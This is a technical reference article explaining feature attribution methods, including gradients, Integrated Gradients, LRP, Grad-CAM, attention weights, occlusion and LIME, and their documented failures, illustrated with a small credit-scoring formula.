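# Feature attribution for explaining model outputs, its documented failures, and the case for revisable attributions

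## What a feature attribution is and what makes one fixed or one-shot

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each part of a machine-learning model's input contributed to the model's output. Researchers call these parts features. They can be columns of a loan application, pixels of an image, or tokens (words and fragments of words) in a prompt. Most large models do too much arithmetic for anyone to follow directly, but a person can at least read a short list of scores.

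A developer looking at a wrong prediction may want an attribution to find out which input caused the error, or whether an image classifier relied on the background instead of the object. Someone refused a loan may want one as grounds to correct or contest the decision. In the United States, a creditor who turns down an applicant must state the "principal reasons", and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor scored (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed using an attribution method to choose these reasons.

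Legal compliance seems to be a minority use, though. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular class of method, at 70.6%. Just over half (52.9%) wanted to debug models, and slightly more wanted to understand patterns in data or to build trust. Only 8.8% mentioned regulation. The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond.

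### Dividing a single score

Most attributions explain one prediction at a time. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write such an attribution as a function φ(f, x, x′) that takes a model f, an input x and a baseline x′ and returns one signed number per feature.

A feature attribution divides a single number, called the explained score, among the input features. The score is usually the probability of one class for a classifier, or the log-probability of one token for a language model. A method also needs a baseline, which is the input or distribution of inputs that represents a feature being absent. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so "without income" has to mean "with some other income". Common baselines are all zeros, the population average, or, for images, a blurred copy of the original.

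Many methods aim for completeness, which means that the scores add up to the explained score at the input minus the explained score at the baseline:

Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

A few papers call an attribution "complete" if it ranks every feature. That is a different property, and "full ranking" is a better name for it.

A small credit model shows why the division can be hard. A lender scores applications by

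f(a, b) = 10a + 20ab

where a is income and b is credit history, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An applicant at (1, 1) scores 30. With (0, 0) as the baseline, which scores 0, there are 30 points to divide between income and history.

The product term in f(a, b) = 10a + 20ab makes it hard to divide the score between income (a) and history (b). Income alone gives f(1, 0) = 10 and history alone gives f(0, 1) = 0. The first 10 points clearly belong to income, but the other 20 appear only when the applicant has both. If the formula were 10a + 20b, the attribution would clearly be 10 points for income and 20 for history.

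| Way of dividing the score | Income | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add income first, then history | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Add history first, then income | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Average the two orders | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Take each away from the full input and record the drop | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Every row is correct arithmetic about the same model. The last row breaks completeness because it counts the shared 20 points twice, but it also shows how many points the applicant would lose without each feature. The formula doesn't determine how to divide the shared points, so attribution methods add their own rule.

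The baseline matters as much as the rule. If the baseline is an applicant with the same income and no credit history, (1, 0), there are only 20 points to explain, and all of them are attributed to credit history. Sarpong and Commey find the same effect with the bare product x₁x₂, where the credit is split evenly under one baseline and goes entirely to one feature under another, and neither result is a mistake. The Wells Fargo proposal specifies both the score being explained, which is the log-odds that the applicant will default, and the baseline, which is the profile of an approved applicant. Its attributions therefore explain why this applicant fared worse than the approved one.

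### What an attribution can be right or wrong about

An attribution may add up and still misdescribe the model. Giving the applicant 0 points for income and 30 for history satisfies completeness, but setting income to zero takes the score from 30 to 0, so income matters. This attribution lacks faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model computes. It might still have plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. A loan officer who believes in repayment records, for example, could find it sensible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates the two properties and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where explanations have legal consequences.

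Checking whether an attribution is faithful requires knowing how to interpret its scores. Shanklin and colleagues point out that people can read the same list of scores as a prediction of how the model's score will change, as a ranking, or as a selection of the top few features. The averaged split, 20 for income and 10 for history, is correct as a ranking but wrong as a prediction, because removing income lowers the model's score by 30 and removing history lowers it by 20.

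A faithful attribution describes the model, so if the model is wrong about borrowers, the attribution describes its error. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that explaining the model and explaining the data call for different treatments of correlated features. One can fill in an absent feature without regard to the known features, or with values they make likely. They hold that neither approach is better in general and that the right choice differs between their two examples, credit risk and biological discovery.

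The attributions so far have been local, meaning that they score features for one applicant. A global attribution scores features for the model as a whole. If incomes and histories were spread evenly and independently over the scale, the averaging rule would give income 7.5 points and history 2.5 on average, a ratio of three to one. The ratio for the applicant at (1, 1) is two to one, and history contributes nothing to the score of an applicant with full income and no history. Some global methods do not average local scores. SAGE, which Sarpong and Commey discuss, divides up the model's predictive performance over a whole dataset. Local and global attributions are easy to confuse in practice. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), a study of a medical prediction dashboard, participants had to name the feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction,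 and they were repeatedly unsure whether to read the patient's own explanation or the ranking for the whole model.

### Other things that go by the name of attribution

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish feature attribution from data attribution, which credits training examples, and from component attribution, which credits parts of the network such as neurons or layers. For the lender, data attribution would identify which past loans in the training file raised this applicant's score, and component attribution would identify which units in the network contributed to it. The three share many techniques, but a score for one can't substitute for a score for another. Researchers who study the inside of networks also use "feature" to mean a direction or unit in the network's internal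 activity. This is an internal feature, as distinct from an input feature such as income.

In work on language models, "attribution" often means citing sources. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers on generating text with supporting evidence in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*. A good citation lets a reader verify a statement, but it does little to explain why the model produced it, as Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. The model may have written the statement from what it learned in training and then attached a document that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) therefore requires both that the cited document support the statement and that the model relied on the document.

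Confusing attribution with causal effects in the world probably has the most serious consequences. Setting a to 0 in the lender's formula shows how the formula responds, not whether a raise would make the applicant more likely to repay. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature's causal effect as the change in the average outcome when someone sets the feature to a high value instead of a low one, and compares it with scores from SHAP, a widely used attribution method, on small simulated systems. A feature that the outcome causes can score high without affecting the outcome. In lending, calls from debt collectors would be an example, because they accompany default but blocking them would not prevent it. Conversely, when one feature affects the outcome entirely through a second, the predictor relies on the second and the first scores low, even though changing the first would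 change the outcome considerably.

### Four things critics mean by "fixed" and "one-shot"

Critics in several fields object to attributions that someone computes once and hands over, using words like "static" and "one-shot" for them. This reference sorts their complaints into four groups: the attribution doesn't state what question it answers, it relies on a single trained model, it gives an estimate without its uncertainty, or nobody tests it after delivery. The distinction is useful because fixing one problem can leave the others in place. For example, a lender might add careful error bars to an attribution without stating what question it answers.

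Suppose the lender approves anyone with 25 points or more, and the applicant at (1, 1) asks why she got the loan. The lender divides her points and reports 20 for income and 10 for history, but she asked about the decision. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the same averaging rule splits the credit equally, because neither feature secures approval alone and both together do. Both answers are correct, but a reader can't tell from the two numbers alone which question they answer. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that text generation makes this ambiguity worse, because each token is first an output and then an input. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the preceding French words help predict "noir", while "black" in the prompt accounts for its meaning. Nguyen proposes an attribution contract that states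 the score being explained, what stays fixed, the target output, the generation process and the features eligible for credit.

A separate complaint is that these attributions rely on one trained model. Suppose income and history rise and fall together so closely in the lender's records that a and b are nearly equal for everyone. Then 10b + 20ab fits the records about as well as 10a + 20ab and gives the applicant the same 30 points, but averaging now gives history 20 and income 10, the reverse of before. Statisticians call the set of models that fit the same data about equally well a Rashomon set. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of this set. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a credit example with income and debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 retrainings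 that differ only in the random seed, SHAP can rank income as the top driver about half the time and the ratio the other half. This is a bigger problem for someone trying to learn about borrowers, for whom the choice among equally good models is noise, than for an applicant contesting a decision, for whom only the model that made it matters.

The third complaint is that scores are reported without any indication of their uncertainty. Two features give only two orders to average, but the number of orders grows very quickly as features are added. Beyond about 20 features, exact calculation is generally impractical, so programs average a random sample of orders. For the credit applicant, a program that sampled one order would report either 10 points for income and 20 for the other feature, or 30 and 0. Even an average of ten random orders would typically miss income's true score of 20 by about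 three points. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) reports 90% credible intervals around each feature's score, including for applicants in the German Credit dataset. Where the intervals are wide and overlap, the ranking of those features means little.

Thin training data, like sampling, can make an attribution uncertain. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*. Decision trees sort cases into groups and predict from the share of positive cases in each, so a group with 20 positives out of 50 predicts 0.40. With two more cases whose outcomes are unknown, the share could be anywhere from 20/52 to 22/52, or roughly 0.38 to 0.42. Zhu and colleagues carry such ranges through the calculation, so that each feature receives an interval instead of a point.

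The last complaint is that often nothing happens to an explanation after it reaches its reader. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that explanations are often "generated and discarded". Mathur and Desai, who work on human-computer interaction, object in *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) to treating explanations as artifacts that are "produced, delivered and received", and they call the usual way of evaluating them largely one-shot. The survey *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had already distinguished static explanations, which a person receives once, from interactive ones, which take the person's feedback as input.

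Researchers who build interpretability agents, AI systems that investigate other models, use "one-shot" more narrowly. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), the one-shot system is a language model that receives a fixed batch of experimental results and writes its interpretation in a single pass. By contrast, the system in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) guesses what an image model relies on, tests the guess on new images, and investigates further if the guess fails. These agents mostly write descriptions in words, often of a network's components, so their success does not guarantee that the same approach will work for lists of input scores.

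The credit applicant could use a test of that kind. She is told that her history earned 10 points and wonders whether it would have earned them without her income. Querying the model without her income gives f(0, 1) = 0, so it would not have. A one-shot attribution, in the strict sense, is computed once under one set of choices and delivered with no later step at which such a result could change it. Revision is that later step, in which the explanation of an unchanged model is changed because of new evidence about the model or a clearer question. Retraining the model and explaining the new version does not count as revision, since the first explanation may have been wrong about the first model.

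## Attribution from gradients, paths and attention

Although nobody can divide a neural network's score by hand, as one can with the lender's formula, software can calculate how fast the score changes as each input changes. This rate is called the gradient, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every input. Training already requires the same kind of calculation, so gradients take little compute and the standard machine-learning libraries all provide them.

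### The gradient and input times gradient

The simplest method uses the gradient itself as the attribution:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

For an image classifier this produces a number per pixel, which researchers usually draw as a heatmap called a saliency map. For the lender's formula, f(a, b) = 10a + 20ab, where a is income and b is credit history, the applicant at (1, 1) gets

∂f/∂a = 10 + 20b = 30

∂f/∂b = 20a = 20

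These numbers are rates. Lowering her income by 0.01 would cost her 0.3 points. Rates depend on units, so if the lender recorded income from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the gradient for income would shrink to 0.3 although the model behaved exactly as before. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value removes this dependence:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

This method, called input times gradient, is borrowed from linear models, where a feature's weight times its value is exactly what it adds to the score. For the applicant at (1, 1), it again gives 30 for income and 20 for history, because both values are 1. These attributions sum to 50 instead of 30 because the 20 joint points are counted twice, as they are when each feature is removed separately from the full input.

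Multiplying the gradient by the input has side effects on images. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0. If 0 encodes black, the map for a classifier that correctly recognizes a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball. The product can also look sharper than the gradient merely because the photograph has sharp edges.

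Both methods also fail under saturation, when a score has stopped rising. Take f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2, with 0 as the baseline. The score went from 0 to 1 and x is the only input, so x must have produced the change. But the function is flat beyond 1, so the gradient at 2 is 0, and input times gradient is 2 × 0 = 0. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use the same function, written as a small network, to argue that a gradient at one point can't serve as an attribution. Much the same problem arises when a classifier already gives its answer a probability of 99.9%, since more evidence barely changes that probability.

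### Averaging away the noise with SmoothGrad

Saliency maps made from raw gradients tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues changed an image so slightly that a person could not see the difference and the classifier kept giving the correct answer, but the gradient for a single pixel still swung sharply as the image changed. Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z), so the function the network computes has kinks where the gradient jumps.

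SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

φ = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. In the 200 images they inspected, the averaged maps were consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient. They judged this by eye and acknowledged that scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case the smoother map would be more plausible but less faithful.

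SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of the input adds some noise to its maps. *AdaptGrad* (2024) observes that many of these copies contain values outside the input's valid range, and puts the resulting share of noise in the maps as high as 12.6%.

SmoothGrad solves neither of the problems in the worked examples. Noise that averages to zero leaves the credit attributions at 30 and 20. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 rarely reaches the sloping part of the function, so the average gradient is only about 0.006. SmoothGrad measures the typical slope near the input. Galinkin (2022) supports this reading in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, reporting that SmoothGrad agrees on average with a continuous version of LIME when both use the same noise. LIME fits a simple model to a network's outputs around one input.

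### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. Their method collects gradients all the way from the baseline to the input instead of only at the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the features move in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x at a constant rate. The integral is the average gradient along this line, and the factor in front is the feature's total change.

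For min(x, 1) at x = 2, the path visits the points 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so

φ = 2 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

and x receives the whole change. For the credit applicant, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) visits the points (α, α):

income: ∫₀¹ (10 + 20α) dα = 10 + 10 = 20

history: ∫₀¹ 20α dα = 10

The scores now sum to 30. The gradient at (1, 1) gave income all the joint points, as though her history had been complete from the start. Along the path, history builds up gradually, so income and history each get half of those points.

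A program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using 20 to 300 steps and checking that the attributions roughly sum to the change in score. With ten steps, their formula gives the applicant 21 and 11, a total of 32, which shows that ten is too few. With 50 steps, the total is 30.4. This check can detect a coarse approximation but not a badly chosen baseline or path.

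The original paper also shows how these scores can help a developer debug a network. In a network that predicted whether molecules would be active against a biological target, several atoms got identical attributions despite being bonded to different neighbours. This looked wrong, but the researchers had to investigate the network itself to find the defect, which was that the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

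### What the axioms secure

When a saliency map looks odd, either the model or the attribution method may be at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that reliably distinguished these cases, so they justified Integrated Gradients with axioms, which are properties that any attribution method ought to have.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature and their scores differ, that feature scores above or below 0 | What to do when several features differ |
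| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same attributions | Whether those attributions describe the function well |
| Completeness | Attributions sum to the change in score from baseline to input | How to divide the total |
| Linearity | Attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their attributions | How to treat products and other nonlinear parts |
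| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output scores 0 | Whether a feature that scores 0 is irrelevant |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines get equal scores | How to split credit between features with different roles |

The plain gradient fails sensitivity on min(x, 1), for example, because it is 0 when x > 1. The gap in the dummy axiom matters in practice because Integrated Gradients gives 0 to any feature that equals its baseline. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that, with an all-black baseline, the black pixels of a blackbird get 0 even if the classifier depends on them.

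For the applicant at (1, 1), these axioms determine the attributions. Linearity lets us treat 10a and 20ab separately. History has no effect on 10a, so by the dummy axiom and completeness all 10 points go to income. In 20ab the two features are interchangeable and have equal values, so symmetry and completeness give them 10 points each. The totals are 20 for income and 10 for history, the same as from averaging the two orders.

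The axioms do not always determine a single attribution. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output of 1 to x₁, which is the smaller value throughout the path. Averaging over the orders in which the features can be changed from their baseline values gives each feature 0.5. Both methods satisfy every axiom in the table, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers seems "somewhat subjective".

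They had nonetheless claimed that path methods, which integrate gradients along some path from baseline to input, are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and dummy. The claim rests on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project among its users. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn showed that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. In the cost problem, costs never fall as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share, but a network's output can fall as an input rises, and attributions can be negative. Without those restrictions, methods that use paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms, but the theorem covers only paths on which no feature reverses direction.

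With the lender's formula, such a path can give income a negative attribution even though more income never lowers anyone's score. Suppose the path starts at (0, 0) and raises income to 1, which adds 10 points to income's attribution. It then raises history to 1, which adds 20 points to history's attribution. Lowering income back to 0 subtracts 30 points from income's attribution, and lowering history back to 0 changes neither. This loop leaves income at −20 and history at +20. If the path makes the loop twice and then follows a straight line to (1, 1), income ends with −20 points and history with 50, which add up to the correct total of 30.

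Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then gave several sets of axioms that single out Integrated Gradients. One set combines symmetry with the requirement that changing a feature's units or zero point should not change its score, and it singles out Integrated Gradients among methods whose paths never reverse. They also show that the method is undefined for max(x₁, x₂) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two inputs are equal all along this path, so the function has a kink at every point and the gradients do not exist.

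The mathematics behind Integrated Gradients is now sound, but it shows only that the method follows from certain principles, not that its scores predict what happens when someone removes a feature. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared attributions with leave-one-out, the drop in the model's score after masking each token in turn. The tests used BERT, a language model from 2018, on two sets of film reviews. The correlation for Integrated Gradients was −0.05 on one set and 0.00 on the other. Some disagreement is legitimate, since leave-one-out counts joint contributions more than once and masking can produce text unlike anything in training. Still, the attributions in these tests gave almost no information about the effect of removing a word.

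### Paths through distributions

Attributions computed along a straight path can also reflect model behaviour that has little to do with the input. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, built a function of two features with a single bump and moved the bump in a circle around the baseline, always far from the input they were explaining. When the bump crossed the line between baseline and input, the Integrated Gradients attribution changed substantially. They call these effects "shadows". On photographs, they found that Integrated Gradients accumulates most of its attribution early, while the path is still far from the image.

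Their alternative, Reveal-IG, moves through probability distributions instead of single inputs. It begins with a broad distribution that carries almost no information about the image, then gradually narrows it around the real pixel values. At each step it measures the model's average score,

G(θ) = E[f(z)], with z drawn from the distribution q_θ

where θ contains a mean and a spread for each feature. A feature's attribution is the part of the change in G that comes from moving its mean and narrowing its spread. Averaging over a wide region dilutes the influence of any one bump near the baseline. In the credit example nothing changes: if the means travel in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), independent noise in income and history averages out and the scores are again 20 and 10.

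Murphy and Shrestha tested Reveal-IG on 1,000 photographs with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. One test restored or removed pixels in order of their positive scores, and Reveal-IG scored 0.234 against 0.076 for Integrated Gradients. Another measured how well the summed scores of random sets of pixels predicted the effect of removing them. Reveal-IG scored 0.080 and Integrated Gradients 0.020, both close to no agreement. On three tables of numerical data, KernelSHAP, which estimates an average over orders of adding features, was better at predicting the direction in which features push the output. Reveal-IG was more stable under small changes to the input than the other gradient methods.

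The improved method took about 1.1 seconds to produce an attribution for a photograph, up from 0.165, and 1.5 seconds for a row of the bicycle-rental table, up from a few milliseconds. The final distribution also keeps some spread, so the attributions sum to a change in the model's average score near the input rather than in its exact score at the input.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score by going backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted each pixel's number to be a share of the prediction, which a gradient is not. Their method assigns the whole output score to the last unit as its "relevance" and then distributes it, layer by layer, to the units that fed into it:

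Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Unit k passes relevance to unit i in proportion to i's contribution, which is its activation aᵢ times the weight wᵢₖ between them. If a unit with relevance 30 received contributions of 2 and 1, it returns 20 and 10. If it received 4 and −1, it returns 40 and −10. The total stays the same at every layer, a property called conservation. Contributions that nearly cancel produce very large relevances. For example, 3.0 and −2.9 would turn 30 into 900 and −870. A common variant, the ε-rule, prevents this by adding a small number to the denominator, which is the sum of the contributions.

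Bach and colleagues acknowledge that conservation doesn't determine a unique attribution, and they define LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy with different results. According to Sarpong and Commey, the ε-rule amounts to input times gradient for networks made only of ReLUs without constant terms. The saturation problem can therefore return. For example, min(x, 1) can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2, the ReLU outputs 0, so the entire score comes from the constant 1, and the ε-rule gives all the relevance to that constant and none to x.

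Products create another difficulty because a rule must specify how to divide relevance between two multiplied quantities. Suppose it divides relevance equally. If the lender's formula is written as 10a + 20ab, income gets 10 from the first term, and income and history get 10 each from the second, for totals of 20 and 10. If the same formula is written as a × (10 + 20b), income gets 15, and the bracket's 15 points divide into 5 for the constant and 10 for history. Income loses five points even though the lender's decisions are unchanged. LRP violates implementation invariance here, and Sundararajan and colleagues had already found a violation in ReLU networks.

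Each attention layer in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, assigns weights to tokens and uses them to average vectors called values. This multiplies the weights by the values, and both depend on the input. Researchers have proposed two main ways to propagate relevance through this product. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the values and the weights, then propagates the weights' half back through the parts of the network that computed them.

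You et al. built two small attention networks that computed the same function but multiplied in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks correlated at only 0.79, while those of Integrated Gradients matched perfectly. On BERT and the shorter film reviews, CP-LRP correlated with leave-one-out at 0.52 and AttnLRP at 0.22. On the longer reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. But in another test, which removed tokens in order of their scores, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews. Neither rule was more faithful in every test, and results on BERT may not hold for much larger models.

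Other recent work makes LRP easier to run. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, show how to compute both transformer variants of LRP as input times a modified gradient, with a few local changes to the ordinary backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this shortcut on forecasting models and averages the size of the scores over many inputs to get a global attribution. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches rules to the basic operations that the software records, so each type of layer doesn't need its own rule.

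Errors caused by missing LRP rules can go unnoticed. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) studied vision transformers that merge image patches or restrict attention to small windows. Extending earlier LRP rules to these models by using raw gradients wherever a rule was missing made relevance either collapse to exactly zero deep in the network or grow several times too large. A standard localization test did not catch the error because the heatmaps still highlighted the right object. The test is also weak on photographs with large, centred objects, where a fixed blob in the middle of the frame scores about as well as possible even though it ignores the image.

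HiLRP restores conservation by sorting the operations in these models into four types (linear maps, products, normalizations or gates, and rearrangements) and applying one rule to each. Nishankar and colleagues prove that these rules preserve the total, so the scores can be read as shares of the prediction, though other divisions are possible. For example, both ways of writing the lender's formula conserved all 30 points, counting the constant, but gave income different scores.

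### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM gives up pixel-level detail and asks which regions of an image supported a particular class. It works on a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors over the image. Each detector k in a late layer produces a feature map Aᵏ, a coarse grid that records where its pattern appeared. These are internal features, so the method credits places in the image by way of what the network found there. An earlier method, class activation mapping, read the importance of each map from the weights of the final layer, but it required a particular architecture and often retraining. Grad-CAM gets the importance from gradients instead:

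αₖ = average over all positions (i, j) of ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Here y is the score for the chosen class before the network converts it to a probability. Suppose a wheel detector has weight 0.5 for "car" and a fur detector has weight −0.2. A position where the wheel detector responds with 4 and the fur detector with 0 gets 2.0. Where they respond with 1 and 5, the sum is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, and the ReLU turns it into 0. The program then enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

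*Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) places Grad-CAM in the same family as input times gradient because Grad-CAM multiplies activations by averaged gradients. Grad-CAM is not complete, partly because the ReLU discards all evidence against the class. The enlarged map also looks smoother and more precise than the grid it comes from. Grad-CAM also needs a late layer whose grid still corresponds to places in the image. Nishankar and colleagues report that on EfficientViT, a vision transformer without such a layer, it produced a nearly uniform map and located the object less often than a randomly placed point would.

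### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights look like ready-made attributions. For each token it processes, an attention layer assigns positive weights that sum to 1 across the tokens it can draw on. A reader who sees a weight of 0.9 on the word "terrible" in a film review will conclude that the word caused the negative classification.

An attention weight measures how much of a token's value enters the average, not what the value contains. Suppose a token with weight 0.9 has the value 0 and another with weight 0.1 has the value 10. The output is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and all of it comes from the token with the small weight. Large models also stack many attention layers, so each position in the later layers already holds information from other tokens. Attention rollout addresses this by multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers. If one token gives a second token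 a weight of 0.5, and the second gave a third a weight of 0.4 in the layer below, that route contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Rollout still ignores the values and the layers between the attention steps.

The main dispute over attention began in 2019 with recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, rather than transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace reported that learned attention weights often correlated poorly with gradients and other measures of importance. For each input, they also searched for very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and frequently found them. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights give the same answer, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

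Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a model learns its attention together with its other parts, so swapping in new weights for one input at a time shows little about the model as trained. Instead, they trained whole adversarial models to reproduce the original predictions with different attention. When they supplied the weights from each model to a much simpler classifier, the original weights helped it more than the adversarial ones did, so the original weights had captured something useful about the words. They also compared learned attention with uniform weights, because if uniform weights do just as well on a task, there is no reason to interpret attention on that task. They concluded that whether attention counts as explanation depends on the task and on what one means by an explanation.

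Jain and Wallace's result is evidence against treating attention as the only correct explanation of a prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention weights can carry real information. These findings are compatible because the two papers tested different claims. Neither establishes that a weight measures how much an input token contributed to the output.

Later evidence on transformers is mostly against using attention for attribution. In the BERT experiments by You and colleagues, attention rollout correlated with leave-one-out at 0.08 and 0.04 on the two sets of reviews. Rollout beat Integrated Gradients when they removed tokens in order of their scores, but both LRP variants did far better. Arras and colleagues left attention-based methods out of their comparison because earlier studies had found them inferior and because attention weights typically do not relate to a specific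 prediction. Rollout, for example, produces the same map whether one asks about "positive" or "negative", so it does not divide either class's score among the tokens.

Attention weights work better as one part of an attribution than on their own. CP-LRP, which agreed best with leave-one-out on the shorter reviews, multiplies each weight by the value it applies to and carries the result back through the rest of the network. In the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it assigns all the credit to the token with the smaller weight.

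## Attribution from removing features: occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Removal methods run a model again with some features missing and record how its score changes. Unlike gradients and relevance rules, they do not require access to the inside of a network, so they work on any model that returns a number. This includes decision trees, whose scores change in jumps and have no useful gradient.

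For the credit applicant, such a method needs only the lender's scores for four combinations of income and history, with 0 again standing for a missing feature:

f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 10, f(0, 1) = 0, f(1, 1) = 30

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature at a time and leaves the rest of the input alone:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to its baseline)

This gives 30 points to the applicant's income and 20 to her history, and counts the joint points twice. For a photograph, a program typically slides a grey square across it and records the drop in the score at each position. With n features, occlusion takes n + 1 runs of the model. Anyone who doubts a score can repeat the run that produced it.

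Occlusion gives features too little credit when one can substitute for another. Suppose a second lender gives 1 point to any applicant with a guarantor or collateral, and nothing extra for having both. If an applicant has both, removing either one leaves her score unchanged, so occlusion gives each a value of 0, even though removing both would lose her the point.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes several features at once and fits a simple formula to the results. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a program first divides the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as words or patches of an image. It makes many copies of the input with random parts switched off, runs the model on each, and gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original. Then it chooses the coefficients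 of a linear formula g that minimize

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

Here z records which parts are present (1) or absent (0), π(z) is the weight of that copy, and the coefficients w₁ to wₙ are the attributions. LIME limits the number of nonzero coefficients to keep the list readable.

With equal weights on the applicant's four combinations, the best fit is

g = −5 + 20 × income + 10 × history

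so LIME reports 20 for income and 10 for history. The fit is not exact. It gives −5, 15, 5 and 25 where the lender's scores are 0, 10, 0 and 30, because no straight-line formula can reproduce the joint points. If each removed feature halves a copy's weight, the full application counts 1, the two with one feature missing count ½ each, and the empty one counts ¼. The attributions become about 23.3 and 13.3.

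If each removal multiplies the weight by r, income gets 10 + 20/(1 + r) and history gets 20/(1 + r). As r shrinks towards 0, the scores approach occlusion's 30 and 20. The number of joint points LIME counts twice therefore depends on how local the user chooses to make the explanation, and the lender's formula provides no basis for that choice.

LIME can still be good for catching errors. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group.

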